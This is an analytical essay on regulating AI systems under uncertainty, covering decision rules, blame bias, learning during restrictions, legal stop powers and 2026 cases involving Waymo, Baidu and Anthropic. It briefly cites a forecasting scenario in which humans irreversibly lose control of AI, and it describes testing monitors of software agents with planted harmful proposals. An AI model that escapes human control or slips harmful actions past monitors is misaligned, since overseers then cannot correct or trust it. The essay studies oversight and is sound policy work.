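In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) supports this approach for advanced AI and argues that waiting for precise numbers could delay regulation until it is too late. Sunstein (2024) is more cautious in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and they could hardly accept the worst outcome.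 Stephen Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the threat must be realistic.

The condition about gains is hard to meet. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up very large benefits for health, safety and income. A society that applied maximin to every conceivable catastrophe could spend so much on the first few that it had nothing left for dangers with a 90% chance of happening.

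#### The case for expected costs

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that a regulator's decision implies a probability even if the regulator refuses to state one. A regulator that cares only about expected cost and leaves the system in use in the catastrophe example is acting as if *p* were below 0.3%. Stating the probability at least lets others challenge it.

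Phillips-Robins also considers the precautionary principle too indeterminate to guide decisions about extreme risks. If the withdrawn model would have helped to stop a deadly pandemic, withdrawal also has a catastrophic worst case, and maximin may no longer favour it.

Sunstein has a good reply to the argument about implied probabilities. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about strangers and mysterious noises, but that wouldn't make those probabilities reliable. Similarly, a regulator's choice may imply that *p* is below 0.3% without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

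Tokson thinks that experts can do better than guess the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps, such as developing AI that surpasses humans and failing to align it with human goals. They can then estimate the probability of each step from past events and multiply the results. But this also compounds the uncertainty in the estimates. If there are three steps and each has a probability between 10% and 50%, the result lies between 0.1% and 12.5%. In the catastrophe example, that range is wide enough to support continuing, restricting or withdrawing the system.

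Phillips-Robins admits that expected costs become unreliable when they depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Raising the assumed loss from 1,000 to 1 million lowers the threshold for continuing roughly a thousandfold, although nobody can check either figure. He therefore wants agencies to justify such decisions in words as well as numbers.

#### Choosing between them

*Break-even analysis* sometimes lets a regulator avoid the dispute. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worthwhile anywhere in that range, so the regulator needs no probabilities. In the catastrophe example, the regulator only has to decide whether *p* is above 2%, which is easier than estimating *p* exactly.

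Expected costs are the better guide for driverless taxis, because crash records let us estimate the range of likely harm and human drivers are a known danger. Precaution is more convincing when the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it requires little sacrifice, as when a developer delays a model for a month to finish a safety test. If precaution would also require a very large sacrifice, Sunstein accepts that decision theory can't settle the choice. He still considers strong protection against a genuine catastrophe reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

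Both approaches can fail if the regulator has left an important possibility off its list. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) proposes giving each possibility a *degree of membership*, a number between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1.

Dominitz and Manski combine this idea with *minimax regret*, which means choosing the measure with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse a measure turns out than the best one in hindsight. With the original costs, the largest regret is 16 for continuing, 4 for restriction and 8 for withdrawal, so restriction is best under this rule. If the regulator adds the catastrophe as a third possibility and multiplies the regrets there by its degree of membership, restriction remains best while that degree is below about 0.027,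 and withdrawal is best above it. This lets a regulator take a remote possibility seriously without letting it dominate the decision. But a degree of membership of 0.02 is no easier to justify than a probability of 0.02, and Dominitz and Manski do not yet know whether decision-makers find the idea useful.

### How blame distorts the decision

Even a regulator with good estimates may choose badly if it fears blame for some mistakes more than others. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator that chooses an extent of approval *y*, from 0 for a ban to 1 for full approval. Partial approval could mean approving the product in only some districts or after a delay. The product's true value later becomes known, and critics compare the regulator's decision with the best one in hindsight.

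The regulator doesn't know the odds, so it tries to minimise the worst criticism it could face. Let *v*₀ be the value of keeping things as they are, *m* the product's highest possible value and *l* its lowest. If the product turns out as badly as possible, the regulator's error is *y*(*v*₀ − *l*). If it turns out as well as possible, the error is (1 − *y*)(*m* − *v*₀). The worst criticism is smallest when these errors are equal, which gives

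*y* = (*m* − *v*₀)/(*m* − *l*)

Suppose a driverless fleet could bring a net benefit of 10 or a net loss of 20, compared with 0 for banning it. The regulator would approve it in a third of the city. If critics punish the regulator three times as heavily for visible harm as for lost benefit, the regulator would treat the possible loss as 60 and approve the fleet in only a seventh of the city.

If the good outcome had an 80% chance, full approval would be worth 4 on average, compared with 1.3 for approval in a third of the city and 0.6 for approval in a seventh. If the bad outcome had the 80% chance, approving a smaller area would limit the damage. The unequal blame is harmful because it reduces approval whatever the odds.

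The same bias would distort the original cost table. If the regulator expects to be blamed three times as heavily for harm from continuing when the problem is fundamental, it will count that cost as 60 instead of 20. It will then restrict the fleet once *p* passes 0.04 instead of 0.14. At a *p* of 0.1, it would restrict the fleet at an expected cost to the public of $4.4 million, although the expected cost of continuing would be $3.8 million.

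In Malladi's model, the regulator limits approval even when it expects to learn nothing more, so a regulator that approves something cautiously and gradually isn't necessarily gathering evidence. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, whose team was ready to recommend a new insulin after four months. Miller's supervisor refused because, if anything went wrong, people would say the agency had rushed. This is one former official's account, but Malladi also cites research on the agency's drug reviews. It found that the agency often took a long time to review drugs after companies had submitted all their evidence, though it eventually approved nearly all of them.

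Researchers disagree about which mistakes attract more blame. The economist Milton Friedman argued that drug regulators worry only about approving something harmful. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks patient groups have made delays more visible. In Malladi's model, a regulator that faces more blame for delay than for harm approves too much.

For driverless cars, harm from the technology is probably easier to see than harm from restricting it. Footage of the Waymo car trying to pass the police circulated widely, but nobody would blame the Department of Motor Vehicles if a passenger who could no longer take a Waymo on the freeway were hurt in an ordinary taxi. The repeated construction-zone entries were a good reason to act, so this doesn't show that publicity drove California's decision. A regulator can guard against the bias toward visible harm by publishing its estimates of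 *p* and the costs when it decides, including the injuries it expects from human drivers, so that critics can judge the decision by what it knew at the time.

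## Allowing for what can still be learned

A regulator's estimate of *p* can improve after it decides, but how much depends on the decision. Crashes, near misses and uneventful miles are all evidence about whether the flaw is temporary, and the regulator gets that evidence only while the fleet keeps driving. If the taxis stay away from level crossings for six months, they won't injure anyone there, but the regulator may know little more about how they handle crossings than it did on the first day. The developer may also lack the recordings it needs to fix the flaw.

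The regulator can therefore restrict a system because it doesn't know whether the shortfall is temporary, and the restriction can then stop it from finding out. How serious this problem is depends on where new knowledge comes from. In *learning by use*, people discover a system's faults by running it. In *learning by waiting*, knowledge accumulates over time through research, tests and experience elsewhere, whether or not anyone uses the system.

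### Releasing imperfect cars early

A well-known argument for learning by use comes from a simulation of American road deaths, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). The user supplies assumptions, including how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older cars can receive upgrades. The model then calculates the resulting deaths.

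In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017), Kalra and Groves compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They found that early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios they ran, and over the short term in most of them. The table shows two of the scenarios.

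| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Both scenarios assume that the cars improve faster when the public uses them, but developers can also learn from test drivers and simulators. We can roughly estimate how much this matters by assuming that adoption and safety rise in straight lines between the dates in the table, which gives almost the same ratio of lives saved in the two scenarios as RAND's. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect by 2035 without selling any, and people then adopted them as quickly as in the second scenario, the cars would save about 750,000 lives by 2070. So about a third of the gap between the scenarios comes from faster improvement, and the rest mainly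 from the head start in adoption.

By the same calculation, cars that are 10% more dangerous than human drivers at release would still save almost 1.1 million lives if they improved to the same level by 2035, because few people would own one before they improved. If they never improved and people kept buying them, they would cause about 125,000 additional deaths. The argument for releasing them therefore depends on knowing that the shortfall is temporary, which is what the regulator is trying to find out.

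Kalra also warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thinks the right release point is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and says this did not influence the work.) Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, finds the arguments for and against early release equally hard to dismiss. People also die of cancer while a new drug is being tested, but few would accept that as a reason to skip the trial.

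### Approval, use and withdrawal

A regulator can learn about a system both before and after approving it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, work out how to divide the learning between the two periods. In their model a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Everyone starts with the same probability that it is good and updates it as evidence arrives.

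Before approval, evidence comes from trials, which cost money. The trials continue while the probability that the product is good stays between two limits. If the probability falls to the lower limit, the developer abandons the product, and if it rises to the upper one, the product goes into use. Use produces more evidence, perhaps at a different speed. This evidence costs nothing to collect, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. If enough unfavourable evidence lowers the probability to a third limit, the regulator withdraws the product for good.

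The withdrawal limit lies below the approval limit, so evidence too weak to get a product approved can be strong enough to keep it in use. How far below depends mainly on how much the regulator learns from use. Under the model's assumptions, the regulator should withdraw the product when the odds that it is good fall to

(yearly harm if bad / yearly benefit if good) × (*a* − 1)/*a*

where *a* = ½ × [1 + √(1 + 8*r*/*s*²)]. Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *s* measures how informative a year of use is. Suppose that a bad fleet does three times as much harm a year as a good one does good, and that *r* is 5%.

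| How often a year's record points the right way | Withdraw when the chance that the fleet is good falls below |
|---|---|
| 50% (use reveals nothing) | 75% |
| 56% | 55% |
| 69% | 20% |
| 84% | 7% |

If running the fleet reveals nothing about whether it is good or bad, the regulator should withdraw it as soon as its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. If a year's record correctly indicates which it is 69% of the time, the regulator should keep the fleet running until it is four times as likely to be bad as good. This high threshold depends on two assumptions. The first is that withdrawal is permanent, so a mistaken withdrawal loses the benefits of a good fleet forever. The second is that a bad fleet does harm at a steady rate, so the regulator always has time to react. The regulator should act much sooner if it can restrict the fleet and later let it return, or if it fears a single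 catastrophe.

#### Who pays for the harm

The developer makes many of these decisions, and its interests differ from the public's. In the model, the developer earns the same income whether the product is good or bad. Without regulation, it would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

Making the developer pay for harm can correct this, but Henry and colleagues find that full compensation is often too much. Suppose a good fleet is worth $100 million a year to society, of which the developer receives $40 million. A bad fleet also earns the developer $40 million but costs everyone else $100 million, a net loss of $60 million. If the developer must pay the full $100 million, it bears the whole net loss from a bad fleet but receives only 40% of the benefit from a good one. It will then test too little and withdraw too soon. If it pays $64 million instead, it bears 40% of the net loss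 and will withdraw the fleet exactly when a regulator acting for society would. It will still test too little before release, because it pays the full cost of the tests.

The best combination of rules depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. If that share is small, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal limits that are best for society and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation. If the share is large, the regulator should drop liability and make both limits more lenient, because the developer would otherwise stop testing too early. Henry and colleagues cite Covid vaccines, for which several governments gave manufacturers legal protection.

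Driverless taxis could also qualify for a lenient withdrawal limit, since pedestrians benefit from safer cars without paying fares. But in the model, everyone sees the evidence as it arrives. If a developer leaves part of a crash out of its report, as Cruise did in 2023, a lenient limit can let a hazard go unnoticed.

#### Who looks for the harm

The developer may not want to learn how harmful its product is. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus study a developer that can spend some of its resources on finding out, which lowers its chance of finishing the product. The developer can only lose by investigating if the regulator allows products of unknown harm and fines those it knows to be harmful. It also has nothing to gain from investigating if the regulator bans products of unknown harm but takes all the profit from products whose harm is known in fines.

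To encourage early research, the regulator therefore has to depart from the policy that would be best after release. For example, it can threaten to ban a product whose harm nobody has investigated, while keeping fines low enough that an honest developer still makes a profit. Figueroa and colleagues assume that nobody can easily modify the product, which fits asbestos better than software. A developer that can modify its system has another reason to investigate, because it may be able to remove any harm it finds.

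### When slower adoption pays

Economists disagree about whether society should adopt AI slowly while learning about its dangers. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about learning.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. A new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster, and each year without one makes the flaw less likely, however few people use the technology. After a disaster, some industries can't return to the old technology. An industry should therefore switch to the new one only when the gain this year exceeds

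chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

In their example, there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists, and a flawed technology has about a 5% chance of disaster each year. Half of the industries using it would be unable to switch back. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance each year that an industry has a disaster and cannot switch back, so switching is worthwhile at first only if the loss from being stuck is less than 200 times the yearly gain. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance of a flaw falls to about 3% and the limit rises to about 1,200 times the yearly gain. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

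If the difference is 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology spreads more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model partly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. When they assume small damages instead, faster growth speeds up adoption.

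Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion because he assumes that society learns about AI's harms by using it. In the first of his model's two periods, society chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the level of adoption, ranging from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

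Let μ be the probability that AI is harmful, *b* its benefit, *d* the damage if it is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*

The first two terms are the expected result now, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be harmless. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its payoff formula.) With *b* at 1, *d* at 4 and δ at 0.9, the limit is 39%, compared with 25% without the chance to learn.

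The table uses these numbers to compare the two kinds of learning. For learning by waiting, research has an assumed 50% chance of detecting a real harm before the second period. Each entry shows the best level of adoption in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | By use, reversible | By use, irreversible | By waiting, reversible | By waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
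| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 35%, AI does more harm than good on average, but it is still worth adopting if society can learn about the harm only by using AI and can reverse the decision. At 20%, society should wait if research can find the harm and adoption is permanent, but should adopt AI for about two thirds of its possible uses if only use can reveal the harm.

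The first column probably overstates the case for adoption. In Gans's model, a single period of full use reveals any harm with certainty, but a real failure may be so rare that it doesn't appear for years. Regulators also can't learn from use unless somebody collects the evidence. A million unrecorded conversations with a chatbot would expose users to its faults without giving the regulator any evidence of them.

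In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study a third possibility, which Gans describes as beta testing, where a developer can learn about a system's risks by testing it without society adopting it. They find that unregulated developers are unlikely to reduce the risks as much as society would want. This suggests requiring tests before wide release, if the tests can reveal the kind of harm in question.

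Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans agree on more than their main conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few industries could help society learn, and they recommend keeping a new technology out of the most dangerous uses until its risk is low enough. Gans argues for small-scale experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes from his model that, unless the danger is very great, a pause makes sense only if somebody can learn about the harms during it.

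### Limits on expansion

A regulator often doesn't know what a developer has already learned or how quickly it is learning more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that works best in the worst case, whatever the developer might learn. Under the rule they find, the developer pays a fixed fee to begin and can then expand without further charges up to a hard quota.

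The quota exists because a developer can be too easily reassured. Suppose each further expansion gains $1 million if the system is safe and loses $12 million if it isn't, but the developer bears only $4 million of the loss. The regulator would stop if the chance of harm were above 1 in 13 (about 8%), while the developer would stop only above 1 in 5 (20%). If a year without incidents lowers the chance from 18% to 12%, the developer will continue, but the regulator would still want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism*. Without a quota, the developer could keep expanding on such reassuring evidence until a disaster occurred, and the public's losses could be unlimited.

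The fee doesn't depend on how far the developer expands, so it doesn't affect the decision to stop. If a developer that bears only a third of the loss wants to stop after bad news, the regulator would want it to stop too. A subsidy for each expansion could persuade it to continue anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the fee equal to what the developer would expect to gain if it learned nothing. Learning can only raise that gain, so the developer still has reason to take part.

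This result assumes that the regulator's beliefs stay fixed. If the regulator also learns, the best quota changes with its beliefs. The regulator can then raise the quota when it becomes more confident that the system is safe, but it shouldn't do so merely because the developer has become more confident.

The developer in that model learns by expanding. In their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo add learning by waiting, which matters because some faults take time to appear. A fleet of 1,000 taxis running for three summer months and a fleet of 250 running for a year drive for the same number of car-months, but only the smaller fleet will drive in snow. With both kinds of learning, the rule that performs best in the worst case is a cap on the system's size at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the size it would choose if it controlled the expansion, given what it knows, and revises the cap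 as evidence arrives.

The developer may go more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it has private bad news or wants to wait for more information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the public then does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator controlled the expansion directly. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later, whereas it might waive a heavy tax on expansion once the developer had expanded. A developer that expected the waiver would ignore the tax. If the system can have only a finite number of sizes, the cap is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would have no reason to abandon.

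Both papers assume that expansion is irreversible. That assumption fits a language model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies, but it fits a taxi fleet poorly, since California removed one from its freeways in November 2026. A regulator that can shrink a system quickly can let it expand faster in order to learn from it. But the harm done in the meantime may still be irreversible, so even an easily recalled fleet needs a limit if one failure could kill many people.

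### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Waiting to learn more helps only if research makes progress in the meantime. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what this means for proposals to slow the most advanced AI. Some of these proposals include both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that limits how far development can fall behind. Whether a regulator can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

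Gan's numbers come from a model built on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and are not estimated from data. The scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

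Without safety research, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so reaching the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work needs at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. The two promises therefore cannot both be kept if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

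Even at 57%, no computing power would be left for development, so Gan also tests a policy that a developer could follow. The developer spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original development plan. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the plan then needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety. Under this policy, the developer keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

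The exact percentages deserve little confidence because the scenario assumes that a developer can do useful safety research before the more dangerous systems exist, that it follows the rule, and that the danger ends when the period does. The more useful result is that a regulator can't guarantee both a level of risk and a return date without evidence of how fast research reduces the risk.

The same arithmetic applies to repairs:

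time needed = log₂(present rate / tolerable rate) × time to halve the rate

The taxis need to go from 5 stops per million crossings to 1, which means halving the rate about 2.3 times. To do this in the promised eight weeks, the developer would have to halve the rate every three and a half weeks. If its earlier repairs took ten weeks to halve the rate, 23 weeks is a more realistic estimate. And if part of the rate comes from a fault that no repair can remove, the rate will stop halving before it reaches 1.

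### Learning during a restriction

A regulator can keep the public away from a hazard and still let the developer gather evidence by studying the system in ways that put fewer people at risk.

| Way of learning | How it reduces the risk | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised use | A person can step in or must approve each action | Failures that the supervisor prevents and nobody records |
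| Shadow operation | The system records what it would do, but a person or an older system acts | How people would respond to its actions |
| Limited users | Few people depend on the system, and they know its faults | Careless or hostile use by the general public |
| Simulation | Nobody is exposed | Situations that the designers didn't think of |

#### Choosing where to test

Supervised driving is a slow way to test a repair if the cars only repeat ordinary trips. Suppose the taxi developer says its repair will cut the rate of stops on the rails from 5 to 0.5 per million crossings. The cars would have to make about 670,000 crossings without a stop to provide 20 to 1 evidence for that claim. At 20,000 crossings a week, the whole fleet would need 33 weeks. If only a tenth of the fleet could continue, with a specialist in each car, the test would take more than six years.

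The developer can shorten the test by running it where the failure is likely. The taxis stop on the rails only when traffic is queuing beyond the crossing. If this happens at 1 crossing in 20, a crossing with a queue provides as much evidence as 20 ordinary ones, and the test needs only 33,000 of them. A tenth of the fleet could finish in 17 weeks if sent to busy crossings at rush hour. If the repair had done nothing, the cars would stop on the rails about three times during the test without intervention, and the specialist could prevent most of those stops. The supervised test would therefore be faster and much safer than leaving the whole fleet in service.

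*An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes a systematic way to choose routes, which groups similar routes and sends the cars to one group until it has a good estimate of the risk there, then moves to an unexplored group. Compared with choosing routes at random, this exposed people to less risk on each deployment and needed fewer deployments. The reduction in risk per deployment was small, but it adds up when the events are rare and serious.

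As with hard simulated layouts, the developer also needs to know how often the cars will meet each kind of route in ordinary service. Roadside cameras or cars with human drivers can collect this data at the crossings that unsupervised cars have to avoid.

#### Shadow operation

A hospital can test a sepsis program in shadow operation by switching off the alerts, letting the program score patients in the background, and comparing the scores with who developed sepsis. If the hospital sees 10,000 patients a month and 1.8% develop sepsis, it will have 180 cases. If the program detects about 60% of them, one month is enough to estimate its detection rate to within about 7 percentage points. The alerts also can't influence the clinicians, so the hospital can see whether the program detects any cases before they do. But the test can't show whether alerts would help patients, because nobody receives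 them.

Shadow driving has the same limitation as a replay. When software runs in the background of a human-driven car, engineers can see that it would have entered a closed lane, but not what it would have done next. Shadow driving is therefore better for finding failures than for measuring how serious they would be.

Software agents can work in a similar way if they propose actions for a person to approve. The regulator can then count harmful proposals before they do any damage. But a clerk who has approved 2,000 correct payments may stop reading them. The regulator can test the clerk the same way it tests an automated monitor, by inserting proposals it knows to be harmful, as long as these payments are blocked even if the clerk approves them.

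#### Continuing to learn after wider use begins

None of these methods will establish whether a very rare failure is a temporary shortfall or a fundamental problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, expect developers to release driverless cars before crash records can provide high confidence that the cars are safe. They would accept less confidence at release if the developer has tested as much as practicable, follows rigorous engineering methods, has a strong safety culture, and commits to acting on what it learns from use. The last condition requires indicators that give earlier warning than crashes, such as how often a car comes too close to a pedestrian.

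This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of evidence, but it relies on a judgement about the developer instead of a measured failure rate. A developer can describe an excellent safety culture and still react slowly to warnings. The regulator can test the commitment during the restriction, while few people are exposed, by checking how quickly the developer reports a new fault and whether it stops the supervised cars without being ordered to.

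## Writing the restriction and the conditions for lifting it

A regulator needs legal power over an AI system to require supervised tests and prompt reports. The developer also needs to know what would end the restriction so that it can plan repairs. Existing laws are weak on both points. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explains when operation may resume.

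### Powers to act before the cause is known

In the European Union, each country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the procedure they follow under the EU AI Act when they have sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
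2. If it doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority takes provisional measures. It can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, and it notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the law treats the measure as justified. The period is 30 days for practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring.

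The authority never needs to know the cause of the failure, but the procedure can be slow. Suppose a program that ranks emergency calls handles 1,000 urgent calls a week and puts one in 200 of them at the back of the queue. If the evaluation takes four weeks and the company uses all 15 working days, the program will misplace about 35 urgent calls before the authority can restrict it. The authority can save time by giving the company a shorter deadline.

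Non-compliance is also different from a high failure rate. The call program might meet every requirement for testing and documentation and still misplace too many calls. Article 82 lets the authority demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding, and could use them to set the tests a model must pass.

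California's rules for driverless cars are better suited to a failure that nobody yet understands. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced them on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, the types of road it uses or its operating hours, or require a person in each car. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the limits apply at once. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the limits stay in force in the meantime.

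The DMV can also demand information about any incident, with a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it.

Under the rules adopted by the California DMV, a company seeking to end a restriction submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't set a failure rate or a number of miles for this decision. Similarly, Article 79 requires an authority to tell the other countries how long its measure will last, but not what the company must prove.

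The United States has no federal law for stopping an AI system. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval before release. When the government wanted OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 that month, it had to rely on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest.

### Three orders of 2026

Three governments restricted AI systems in 2026 in very different ways. The dates and terms below come from company statements and press reports, and in the Chinese case from unnamed officials or others familiar with the matter.

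| | Waymo in California | Robotaxis in China | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 November | April | 12 June |
| What the order stopped | Driverless trips and tests on all the state's freeways | New permits for every company, and so new cars, test projects and cities | Access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States |
| What continued | Trips on city streets | Existing services, except Baidu's in Wuhan | Anthropic's other models |
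| Stated evidence | Incidents on 5 and 6 November, after similar ones in May | More than 100 cars stalled at once | None in the letter to Anthropic |
| Published condition for lifting | Waymo must show "effective corrective actions" | None, though officials ordered a safety review | None |
| Outcome | Waymo still off freeways on 30 November | Permits resumed gradually by late July | Eased on 26 June, lifted on 30 June |

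#### Waymo's freeway ban

California's order has the clearest scope, because it covers only the roads where the cars had failed. The DMV could also suspend all 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled on 19 November, since its rules allow it to suspend any car with an open federal recall of its driving system. But that would also take the cars off city streets, where their safety record is good.

The conditions for return are less clear. CBS News reports that the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". An engineer can design a test for the first two, but the third could cover almost any situation on the road. The published terms also don't include an acceptable failure rate, so Waymo can't tell whether one error in 1,000 construction zones would be good enough.

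Waymo and the DMV hardly disagree about the facts, but Waymo emphasises that nobody was hurt, and the DMV that the cars kept entering closures after repairs. To decide whether the repairs had reduced the danger, the DMV would need to know how many closures the cars approached, and how many they entered, under each software version. Its rules require companies to report each car's total miles every quarter but don't mention freeway miles or closures, so it would have to ask for these figures separately.

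A DMV spokesman quoted in The Straits Times said the entries near Burlingame happened on 5 November, the day before Waymo's latest change. So only the three entries on 9 November are evidence against that change.

Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports a possible cause that would make the problem harder to repair. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo has had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. This is an outside expert's opinion, but Waymo could test it by running its old and new software on the same cone layouts. If only the new software drove through the gaps, adding a rule for cones might be a feasible repair. If both did, the change of method would not explain the problem.

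#### The Baidu outage

On the evening of 31 March, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some in the middle of the road. Wang (2026) writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that police suspected a system failure. No injuries were reported, although online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind.

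The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that officials then stopped issuing new permits across the industry. Baidu's rivals could keep running their existing cars but could not add any while officials investigated Baidu's failure.

Whether the freeze was too broad depends on whether Baidu's rivals had the same flaw. If the fault was in Baidu's own computers, the rivals lost about three months of growth and nobody was safer for it. But if every company's cars stop in the road when they lose contact with a control centre, larger fleets would cause larger traffic jams, and restricting only Baidu would have left the hazard in the other fleets.

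Fortune (2026) compares Baidu's outage with one in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals and Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. The triggers were different, so the comparison shows only that another company's fleet can also fail all at once.

Officials could have learned much more by cutting the connection to ten cars from each company on a closed road and watching whether the cars pulled over or stopped in their lane. They could then have frozen permits only for the companies whose cars stopped in their lane.

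They would also have had to test the help that passengers receive. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the outage to a failure in Baidu's cloud system. It describes a passenger whose emergency calls from the car kept getting cut off, and who rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Repairing the cloud system would not fix these problems. If 100 passengers call at once and ten operators need six minutes for each call, the last ten passengers will wait 54 minutes.

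The freeze began and ended with little explanation. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), the industry review finished in late June and some cities had begun issuing permits again by 23 July. Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. Residents had seen Baidu's cars back on Wuhan's streets since early July, some with safety drivers, and by 3 August passengers could reportedly order them in three districts. Baidu may have made a good repair that officials checked in private, but other companies couldn't learn from it, and outsiders still can't tell whether Baidu had a temporary shortfall or a fundamental safety problem.

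#### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one language model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked potentially dangerous requests, including many about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both.

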